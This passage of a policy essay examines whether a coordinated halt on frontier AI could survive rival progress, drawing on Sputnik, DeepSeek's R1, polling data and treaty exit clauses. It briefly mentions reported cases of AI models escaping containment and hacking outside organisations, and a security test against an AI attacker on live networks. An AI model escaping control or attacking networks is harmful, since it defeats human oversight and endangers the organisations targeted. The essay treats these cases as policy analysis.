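| Live networks | Rerun Zero Energy with a security team that has many copies of Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra usually fails or the team catches it in time |
| Paid work | Let an older model make nine attempts at each freelance project, with a person choosing the best | It matches the newer model's score after counting the person's time |
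| Drug design | Have a specialised tool and the newest general model propose equal numbers of candidates for blind laboratory tests | The specialised tool's candidates work at least as often |
| Robotics | Train a specialised controller under the halt's compute limit and compare it with a newer general model on real machines | It does the factory's tasks as reliably |
| Cryptography | Give many copies of released models the algorithms that the unreleased ones broke | They find the same weaknesses |

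Only the companies and governments that know the details could run the cryptography test. AISI already plans to test Zero Energy both from outside the network and with an existing foothold, which would show how much the setup error helped.

The tests should use models one, two and three generations apart. If an old model needs three copies to match its successor and nine to match the one after that, a nine-to-one advantage in compute lasts two generations. If it needs 300 copies to match the second successor, the same advantage lasts only one generation. Halting states could repeat the tests whenever a rival published a model, but not on models the rival kept private.

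## Whether domestic politics would let a government keep to a halt

Even if a state that halted could defend itself with the AI it had, its voters and legislators might stop believing so after one impressive release by a rival. Suppose American intelligence agencies think China is six months behind when a halt begins, while most people assume it is two years behind. A Chinese company then publishes a model exactly as good as the agencies expected. The agencies' estimate doesn't change, but the public learns that China is eighteen months closer than most people had thought. The government may have good reasons to stay calm but be unable to share them, because doing so would reveal what its spies can see.

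### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, a 22-inch metal sphere that did little except send out a radio signal. President Dwight Eisenhower already knew about the Soviet work on it, according to CIA files declassified sixty years later (VOA, 2017). Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, told Eisenhower at a meeting with advisers on 8 October that the Army could have orbited a satellite with its Redstone rocket a year or more earlier, according to a memo in the National Archives. Quarles also saw an advantage in the launch, since Moscow could hardly object to American satellites crossing its territory after sending its own over other countries.

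The Sputnik launch didn't change the military balance. The United States had several thousand nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union had several hundred. Eisenhower also had photographs from U-2 spy flights, but he couldn't mention them in public. He told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles (1957), suggested wording for a reassuring press release in *Draft Statements on the Soviet Satellite*.

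The physicist Edward Teller compared the launch of Sputnik to Pearl Harbor, and Senator Henry Jackson called for a "week of shame and danger". According to the Eisenhower Library, many people believed that a country able to launch a satellite could probably also hit the United States with nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union had indeed built the rocket as a missile, but it had hardly any of them, and the missile gap that politicians soon warned of did not exist. Within two weeks of the launch, the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) found allies concerned that military power was shifting, and judged that American prestige had suffered a severe blow. In November the Soviet Union put a dog into orbit. In December the first American attempt to launch a satellite rose about four feet and exploded in front of television cameras.

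Eisenhower made many concessions. In 1958 the government set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency to fund military research, and then NASA, which took over an older aeronautics agency with about 8,000 staff and a budget of $100 million. Congress approved about $1.3 billion in extra defence spending and passed an education act that provided around $1 billion for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and languages.

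Eisenhower resisted the larger demands after Sputnik. A committee he had appointed before the launch proposed about $44 billion of new defence measures over five years, more than half of it for fallout shelters, when the whole defence budget was around $40 billion a year. He rejected the shelters and most of the rest, and he declined to pay for a Moon landing. His restraint did not outlast his presidency. John F. Kennedy committed the country to a Moon landing in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man into space, and NASA's budget reached almost $6 billion by 1966.

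It is hard to say how much of the pressure came from the satellite itself. Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* calls the launch a psychological shock to the American public, and the National Archives describes both ordinary people and politicians demanding more spending. But the pollster Samuel Lubell, who interviewed people around the country that autumn, found few who wanted more action than the president did. Politicians had their own reasons to sound alarmed. Within two weeks, an aide told Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, that the issue could make him president if he handled it well. Johnson held hearings, and in January he told his colleagues that whoever won the race for space would have "total control over the earth". Supporters of federal aid to education had wanted a law for years and now had the votes for it. The satellite probably made some response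 unavoidable, but the people who used it had more influence on the size of the response and where the money went.

### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1, an openly available model that reasons at length before answering, on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day, because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling R1 a "Sputnik moment" for AI, as Liu and Widder (2026) recall in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*.

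R1 changed American policy much less than Sputnik had. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI on the day R1 came out, before Washington had taken much notice of the model, and the next day he announced Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, saying that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke the order. In April the government restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, and in July it agreed to allow them again. Several agencies and states banned DeepSeek's app from official devices.

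The alarm rested partly on a misunderstanding about cost. DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million covered the final training run of R1's base model, which took 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It left out staff, earlier experiments and the price of the chips. SemiAnalysis thought the company had spent more than $500 million on chips. Turning the base model into R1 cost another $294,000. Amodei argued at the time that the base model cost about what the usual fall in costs would predict. Chinese open models have since dropped further behind the frontier, on the private-benchmark comparison described earlier. By July 2025 Nvidia was worth $4 trillion, more than before the crash.

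Liu and Widder compared how officials and the public in the United States and China discussed DeepSeek's R1. American officials took DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips as evidence that export controls leaked and needed tightening, while Chinese state media took it as evidence that the controls had failed. American officials also argued that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to build data centres. People on both sides fitted the event to policies they already favoured, and defenders of a halt could do the same. After a Chinese success, they might blame distillation or smuggled chips and call for stricter controls instead of an end to the halt.

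The United States was already racing to develop AI when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so the release did not show whether a policy of restraint could survive. Sputnik is the better precedent, because Eisenhower was trying to hold spending down when it launched.

### Who would press for a restart

Companies and investors would oppose a halt before any rival succeeded, since it would reduce the value of their data centres from the first day. Transformer reports that the industry has used fear of China to fight rules much milder than a halt. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning Californians that SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the same firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, then raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly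 to the industry. Transformer's main funder also pays for work on catastrophic risks from AI, which may bias its account of the industry's motives, but the campaigns are public.

The industry would be divided. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, while Anthropic wants the US government to block those sales. A halt that left existing models in service would also protect the leading developers from newcomers, so some of them might oppose it less than their investors would.

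Defence agencies and their contractors would have their own reasons to press for a restart. The Pentagon's request for AI spending rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and companies that warned about China, such as Palantir and Scale AI, won large contracts in those years. If China fielded a better military system, the government would find it harder to dismiss officers who believed soldiers would die without an equivalent than to dismiss lobbyists.

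### What the public wants

Most Americans would start out sympathetic to restraint. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The share who said too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

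Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys, all of which found more Americans negative than positive about AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten expected AI to cut jobs. A halt would only partly address that worry, because employers could keep adopting existing models. Ortutay and Sanders write that the risk of powerful models escaping human control and hurting humanity has become a more pressing worry. The Center for American Progress points to recent cases in which AI models escaped containment and hacked outside organisations. If a halt worked, such accidents would probably become rarer at home while a rival's successes continued, so the news would gradually help those who wanted to restart development.

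Support for restraint is also shallow. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll in which AI ranked last of 13 issues that voters said they cared about, although half of them thought AI was moving too fast. The poll was commissioned by a group that had no obvious reason to want AI ranked last, since its founder, Alex Bores, is a politician the industry had helped campaign against. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. An ambitious politician could therefore take up the issue after a rival's success, as Johnson did.

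### Would support survive if China continued?

Public support for caution on AI depends heavily on how pollsters word the question. A Fox News poll (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*) and a Gallup survey (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*) both found large majorities for caution. Polls by America's New Majority Project and Public First made the possible loss to China more explicit and found much less support.

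| Poll | Cautious option | Support | Faster option | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | Develop quickly even with fewer rules | 9% |
| Balara | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | 80% | Develop rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 20% |
| America's New Majority Project | Limit development, after considering the threat of China leading | 50% | Develop as quickly as possible | 33% |
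| Public First | Develop responsibly even if countries like China take the lead | 35% | Stay at the frontier | 43% |

These polls differ in date and sample as well as wording. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) found that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the lead might pass to China. America's New Majority Project asked the same people twice. Support for the fastest possible development rose from 19% to 33% after they considered a Chinese lead, so about one in six of those who had not favoured speed changed their minds. If a Chinese success changed the minds of one in six supporters of a halt, 60% support would fall to 50%, though months of alarming news might sway more people than a survey question does.

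Polls taken after R1's release are somewhat reassuring. In March 2025, two months after the release, Swartz's firm found majority support for stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. In May, only 23% wanted companies to develop AI quickly even if that led to mistakes, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). In 2024, before R1, 82% had wanted to slow AI down, according to polling cited by TIME. Nobody seems to have asked the same question before and after R1, so a moderate shift could have gone unnoticed.

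Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36% of Americans already believed China was more advanced in AI than the United States, while only 12% believed the United States was ahead. A Chinese breakthrough would surprise that 36% less than it would surprise most experts. The reaction of older people may be especially important to follow. In the Pew survey, 56% of those aged 65 or over thought American leadership in AI was very or extremely important, twice the share among people under 30. But in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 73% of voters aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited about AI, again the highest share of any age group.

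All these questions concern rules or speed, and a halt goes further. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked voters about a ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, which is closer to a halt. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. A politician who wanted to end a halt could therefore propose replacing it with safety standards, without having to defend an unregulated race.

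Public opinion may not decide whether a government keeps to a halt. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) lists AI among the issues on which Trump has held to positions that most voters reject. A president who believed in a halt might likewise keep it in place even if most voters opposed it.

### Authoritarian governments

An authoritarian government has no opposition party to exploit a rival state's success, and it can limit what people hear. In May 2017, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's best player of the board game Go, the Chinese authorities reportedly told websites not to show the match live. China's leaders still paid attention, and two months later the government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to that plan. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories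 China's Sputnik moment, though officials had begun work on the plan before the match with Ke.

The Soviet response to the American Moon programme suggests that officials and engineers can push a government to compete when voters do not. In 1964, after lobbying by rival design bureaus, Soviet leaders secretly approved a Moon landing of their own. When the Americans landed first, Moscow denied for two decades that it had been in the race. A Chinese government that had joined a halt could probably ignore an American success more easily than Washington could ignore a Chinese one. It could also leave the halt without a public debate that would warn other countries. Transformer argues that Beijing currently cares more about using AI across the economy than about reaching human-level general AI first. If so, an American breakthrough might cause less alarm there.

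### How to test public support

Pollsters could describe a halt and its drawbacks to several thousand people and ask whether they support it. A week later, they could tell some respondents, chosen at random, that a Chinese model had overtaken every American one, tell others that China had used such a model in a cyberattack, and tell the rest nothing. Everyone would then choose between keeping the halt, replacing it with safety standards, and racing. Pollsters should also ask how much the issue would affect respondents' votes, since a small group that cares intensely can matter more than a larger one that cares less.

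Real releases would provide a harder test if pollsters asked the same question every month. The AP-NORC poll had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of about 4.1, so a three-point drop in support after a Chinese release could be chance. Pollsters could detect smaller changes by questioning the same people each time. The polls would need to continue for months, because a government could probably wait out a ten-point drop that faded in eight weeks, while a five-point drop that lasted until an election might end the halt.

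## What terms for leaving or resuming could be agreed in advance

A government that doubts it could keep to an open-ended halt might still accept one with agreed terms for leaving, because such terms make halting alone less risky. In the game based on Jervis, state A had to be two-thirds sure that B would halt before halting itself, because halting alone was worth 0. Suppose an exit clause lets A restart early enough to raise that payoff to 1.5. If p is the probability that B halts, halting is then worth 4p + 1.5(1 − p) to A and developing is still worth p + 2, so A needs to be only one-third sure that B will halt.

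The same clause lets any member leave lawfully, so a minister who wants to restart development no longer has to argue for breaking a promise. If five members each have an independent 5% chance per year of using the clause, the chance that at least one does so within five years is about 72%. Scher and colleagues worry that others might then follow.

### How states have left arms treaties

Three well-known treaties have nearly the same exit clause. A member may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give notice, but no court or council decides whether its reasons are good enough.

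| Treaty | Notice required | Who left | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article X | 3 months | North Korea, January 2003 | First nuclear test in October 2006 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, Article XV | 6 months | United States, June 2002 | First interceptor installed in Alaska in July 2004 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, Article XV | 6 months | United States, August 2019 | Test of a formerly banned type of missile 16 days later |

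North Korea first gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that notice after 89 days, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In 2003 it announced that it had to give the other members only one more day of notice. The members never agreed on whether this was valid, but North Korea had already expelled the inspectors.

President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty without accusing Russia of breaking it. He wanted defences against missiles that other states, such as North Korea and Iran, might build. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake and renounced START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never come into force. No arms race followed immediately, and the two countries had just signed another treaty to cut their deployed warheads. But in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new weapons designed to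 get past missile defences and said they were Russia's response to the withdrawal.

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Washington's formal reason for leaving was a Russian missile that it said broke the treaty. It also argued that China, which had never joined, could build as many such missiles as it liked. An American admiral had told Congress in 2017 that if China had joined, the treaty would have banned about 95% of its missile force. Outsiders were therefore a supporting reason for this withdrawal, though they were the main reason for the other American one.

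### Battleships and the escalator clause

The naval treaties of the 1930s had clauses to deal with outsiders. Members of the London treaty of 1930 agreed not to start building replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. France and Italy refused its limits on smaller warships. The others therefore added an "escalator" clause, which let a member build more if an outsider's construction threatened it, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Japan's Naval Threat* (1938). Britain used the clause in 1936, citing Germany's new navy, as Time reported. Japan used it for submarines, and the US State Department accepted that Japan was "the sole judge" of its own security.

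Japan then left the treaty system. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty in March 1936 (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and included two kinds of trigger for changing its terms. One would automatically raise the limit on battleship guns from 14 inches to 16 if any member of the 1922 naval treaty had not accepted the 14-inch limit by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the limit rose.

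The limit on tonnage depended on judgement. If a state outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired an oversized ship, any member could announce which limits it meant to exceed and why. The members would then consult on how to keep any departures from the limits small, and after three months each could exceed them as announced. Britain had feared that using this clause would "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground", according to papers published by the US State Department.

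Japan began building the *Yamato* behind camouflage nets on 4 November 1937 (Weapons and Warfare's *Yamato 1941 Part I* (2020)). Three months later, the treaty's members asked Japan to deny what they called "persistent and cumulative reports" of oversized ships (chronology on ibiblio). Japan refused to give details but said its silence proved nothing (Papers Past's *Details Refused*). It argued that a country with a weaker navy needed secrecy.

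Britain and the United States invoked the clause at the end of March 1938 without proof that any ship had broken the limits. On 8 March the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull (1938), told the London embassy that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of such a ship. Within days he proposed saying publicly that Japan's refusal left no choice but to believe the reports, and warned that the United States might act alone if the talks dragged on. According to the US State Department, France had been unable to confirm the reports and feared the consequences of the first departure.

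The three months of consultation produced a limit of 45,000 tons, which the members agreed on 30 June, although Hull had wanted no upper limit at all. The navy minister, Duff Cooper, told Britain's parliament that this was more than Britain wanted and that Britain would stay within 40,000 tons for the time being (Hansard, 1938). Germany accepted the same limit, and Italy joined in December (UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938)). France promised to keep to 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded it, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*.

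None of this restrained Japan, and the new limit did not let anyone match the *Yamato*, which displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns. In 1936, naval attachés in Tokyo had already predicted battleships of up to 50,000 tons (US State Department papers). Japan hid the size of the guns by officially labelling them as 40 centimetres, or 15.7 inches, and an American intelligence officer learned of this only in 1944, from a prisoner captured on Saipan (NavWeaps).

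The treaty's members had guessed correctly that Japan was building oversized ships, and they had time for three months of talks because a battleship took about four years to build. Even so, the first American ship of 45,000 tons entered service 14 months after the *Yamato*, when the war had already ended the treaty.

### The nuclear test moratorium

In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban in Geneva. They signed nothing, allowed no inspections and set no notice period. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume, but promised to give warning first.

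France, which was not part of the arrangement, tested its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. The Soviet Union complained that France's NATO allies would benefit, but held off testing for eighteen months after the first French test. At the end of August 1961, it announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb the next day. It carried out more than fifty tests in just over two months, including the largest man-made explosion ever.

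The Soviet government cited the French tests and the crisis over Berlin to justify resuming its own nuclear tests. The French tests were probably more an excuse than a cause, because a series as large as the Soviet one takes months to prepare and France was no match for the Soviet Union. The United States carried out an underground test within two weeks but needed almost eight months to begin a full series in the atmosphere. Kennedy concluded that the country should never again accept a moratorium without inspections.

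A binding treaty followed in 1963, which banned tests everywhere except underground and let members leave with three months' notice. France and China stayed out and tested in the atmosphere for years, yet none of the three original members left. They could keep improving their weapons through underground testing, so an outsider's tests did not leave them behind. The American military chiefs had also supported the treaty only on the condition that the United States stay ready to resume the banned tests. A halt on frontier AI would give its members less of this reassurance than pacing would.

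### Exit terms in the plans for AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty copies the "supreme interests" clause but makes leaving much harder. A member has to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and help the other members certify that it can no longer build dangerous AI. Even after leaving, it can still face protective actions. Scher and colleagues found no withdrawal clause in earlier treaties that goes this far.

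These terms fit the case of a member that wants to race, but a member that fears an outsider would have to give up its chips just when the outsider was breaking out. The draft has no term that would let members resume development in that case. Scher and colleagues expect the restrictions to end when the danger does, for example after alignment researchers have spent years solving problems and experts agree that their methods work. They concede that leaders may one day weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that chose to cancel and build would probably ignore the clause and keep its chips.

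Governments worried about this could make leaving physically harder. Scher and colleagues suggest switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep approving them. Plan A depends on a similar mechanism. If the deal broke down, each side would lose the compute it had built since signing, perhaps through switches its rival controlled, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

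*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has almost no procedure for settling disputes short of that destruction. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but the evidence of an AI breakout might be the split opinion of a panel of experts. A state could also press the switch for unrelated reasons, such as believing that its rival's economy needed chips more than its own did. In reply, a member of the AI Futures Project team welcomed proposals for better procedures and argued that even a loose arrangement would be better than none. Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that putting each country's data centres within the other's reach could invite seizure, or destruction during a false alarm.

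The AI Futures Project's fallback is to resume as slowly as possible while trying to slow China down, but it also lacks a precise trigger. Lifland's two conditions are that talks have failed and that China seems determined to race. Both are matters of judgement, so a president who disliked the pause could declare them met after one bad summit.

### When restraint might become untenable

The halting states could agree to resume when an outsider comes within three months of the halted frontier, draws level with it, gains a clear cyber advantage or automates AI research. Suppose these events happen 9, 12, 18 and 24 months into the halt, and the outsider reaches superintelligence after 30 months. Suppose also that the halting states take four months to notice each event and then consult for three months, as the naval powers did. If they resumed from where they stopped with the same compute as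 the outsider, they would need 18 months to reach superintelligence, as the outsider did after drawing level. The last column assumes, as before, that doubling research speed takes four times the compute.

| Event | Months left when it happens | Months left after noticing and consulting | Compute needed to tie, relative to the outsider's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider nears the halted frontier | 21 | 14 | 1.7 times |
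| Outsider passes it | 18 | 11 | 2.7 times |
| Outsider gains a cyber advantage | 12 | 5 | 13 times |
| Outsider automates AI research | 6 | None | No amount is enough |

These dates are invented, but the pattern should hold whenever progress continues during the delay. With these dates, a state that plans to win by restarting has to act on the first or second event. A state that plans to stop the outsider some other way, and needs two months to do it, could wait for the third event, but neither state could safely wait for the fourth.

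**Nearing the frontier.** Halting states could run the same private tests on the outsider's published models and their own frozen ones. This should be easier than comparing the two countries today, since only one of them would still be advancing. But open models trail further on private questions than on public ones, so whoever picked the tests could shift the trigger date by about four months. Companies that wanted to restart could also weaken their protections against distillation and let the outsider catch up.

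The gap also closes unevenly. In the simple version of Gan's model, an outsider that needs a year to catch up closes half the gap in under four months. A trigger at the halfway mark would therefore end the halt more than eight months before the outsider caught up. Any outsider that keeps developing will eventually get close enough to set off the trigger, so it amounts to a time limit on the halt.

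**Passing the frontier.** The same tests would show whether an outsider had passed the frontier, provided that testers got the best possible performance from both sides' models. Scher and colleagues want regular reviews partly because a new way of prompting can make an old model perform much better. An outsider could avoid the trigger by publishing only weaker models, or set it off for prestige by training a model to do well on the tests. Passing the frontier is also a poor measure of danger, because an outsider may slow down once it has nobody left to copy. But it would be widely reported, and a government without an agreed response would have to improvise one under pressure.

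**A military or cyber advantage.** To test for a cyber advantage, halting states could let the outsider's best available model attack copies of their own networks, defended by the AI they still permit. They would be free to resume if the attacks succeeded at a rate they had agreed was intolerable. The test would miss models that the outsider kept for its spies. A state eager to resume could also fail the test on purpose by neglecting its defences.

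Military advantages are harder to test for. In a paper on international security, OpenAI considers a case in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, producing a century of progress at the old rate by 2040. If that progress let one country find another's missile submarines, it could undermine nuclear deterrence without any general model setting a record. Such an advantage might also come before the outsider reached the halted frontier, so the order in the table is only a guess.

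**Automating AI research.** Lifland's threshold is AI that matches the best human researchers and so fully automates AI research. Inspectors inside a laboratory could estimate how much of the work AI did alone, but analysts outside it would have to look for models that improved faster without more chips. Two releases six months apart would take all the time left in the example without yet showing a trend. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than supporters of deterrence admit. An outsider could also stay formally below the threshold by keeping a few people to approve what its AI had already decided. A trigger would have to come earlier, for instance when AI was doing half the work, and even that would be hard to verify without inspections.

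### Automatic or discretionary

The 1936 rule on guns worked automatically because nobody could dispute whether Japan had accepted the limit by a given date. A model's test scores are much easier to dispute. An automatic trigger would make the threat to restart more believable, but a false alarm could then start a race that no one could stop. An outsider would also know exactly how far it could go without setting off the trigger, or how to end the halt if it wanted to.

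A discretionary trigger lets leaders ask whether the evidence is sound. But within days, Hull went from admitting that the evidence was incomplete to treating silence as sufficient grounds. Leaders can also misuse discretion by refusing to acknowledge a breakout because responding would be expensive.

A treaty could combine the two. A test score above an agreed level would automatically start a consultation with a fixed deadline and require members to share their evidence, but each government would still decide whether to depart. The treaty could also limit the departure. For example, members might raise the ceiling on training runs tenfold for six months, after which the old ceiling would return unless they renewed the change. Without an expiry date, the higher ceiling could stay in place, as the naval limit did after it was raised to 45,000 tons.

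The 1936 treaty also had a milder provision for other changes in circumstances, which let a member depart from its announced building programme but not exceed the limits on ship size. The equivalent for AI would let members add chips or train new defensive tools while keeping the ceiling on general AI. That would probably be the right first response to a rival's cyber advantage, since it would address the threat without restarting the race.

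The right notice period depends on the reason for leaving. If a member leaves to race, the others want a long notice period that gives them at least enough time to decide and act. But if halting states are leaving because an outsider is breaking out, a long notice period helps the outsider because it delays their response. If the draft's 12-month notice period replaced the three-month consultation, halting states that acted on the earliest event in the table would have five months left and would need 13 times the outsider's compute to tie.

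An agreement could set two notice periods, perhaps a year for a member that leaves for its own reasons and a few weeks for members that jointly respond to an outsider. The longer period would protect the other members only if the departing member's chips stayed idle throughout, because otherwise it could spend the year preparing. A state that suspends its notice should also have to start the period again if it later decides to leave, so that no state could leave on one day's notice, as North Korea did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
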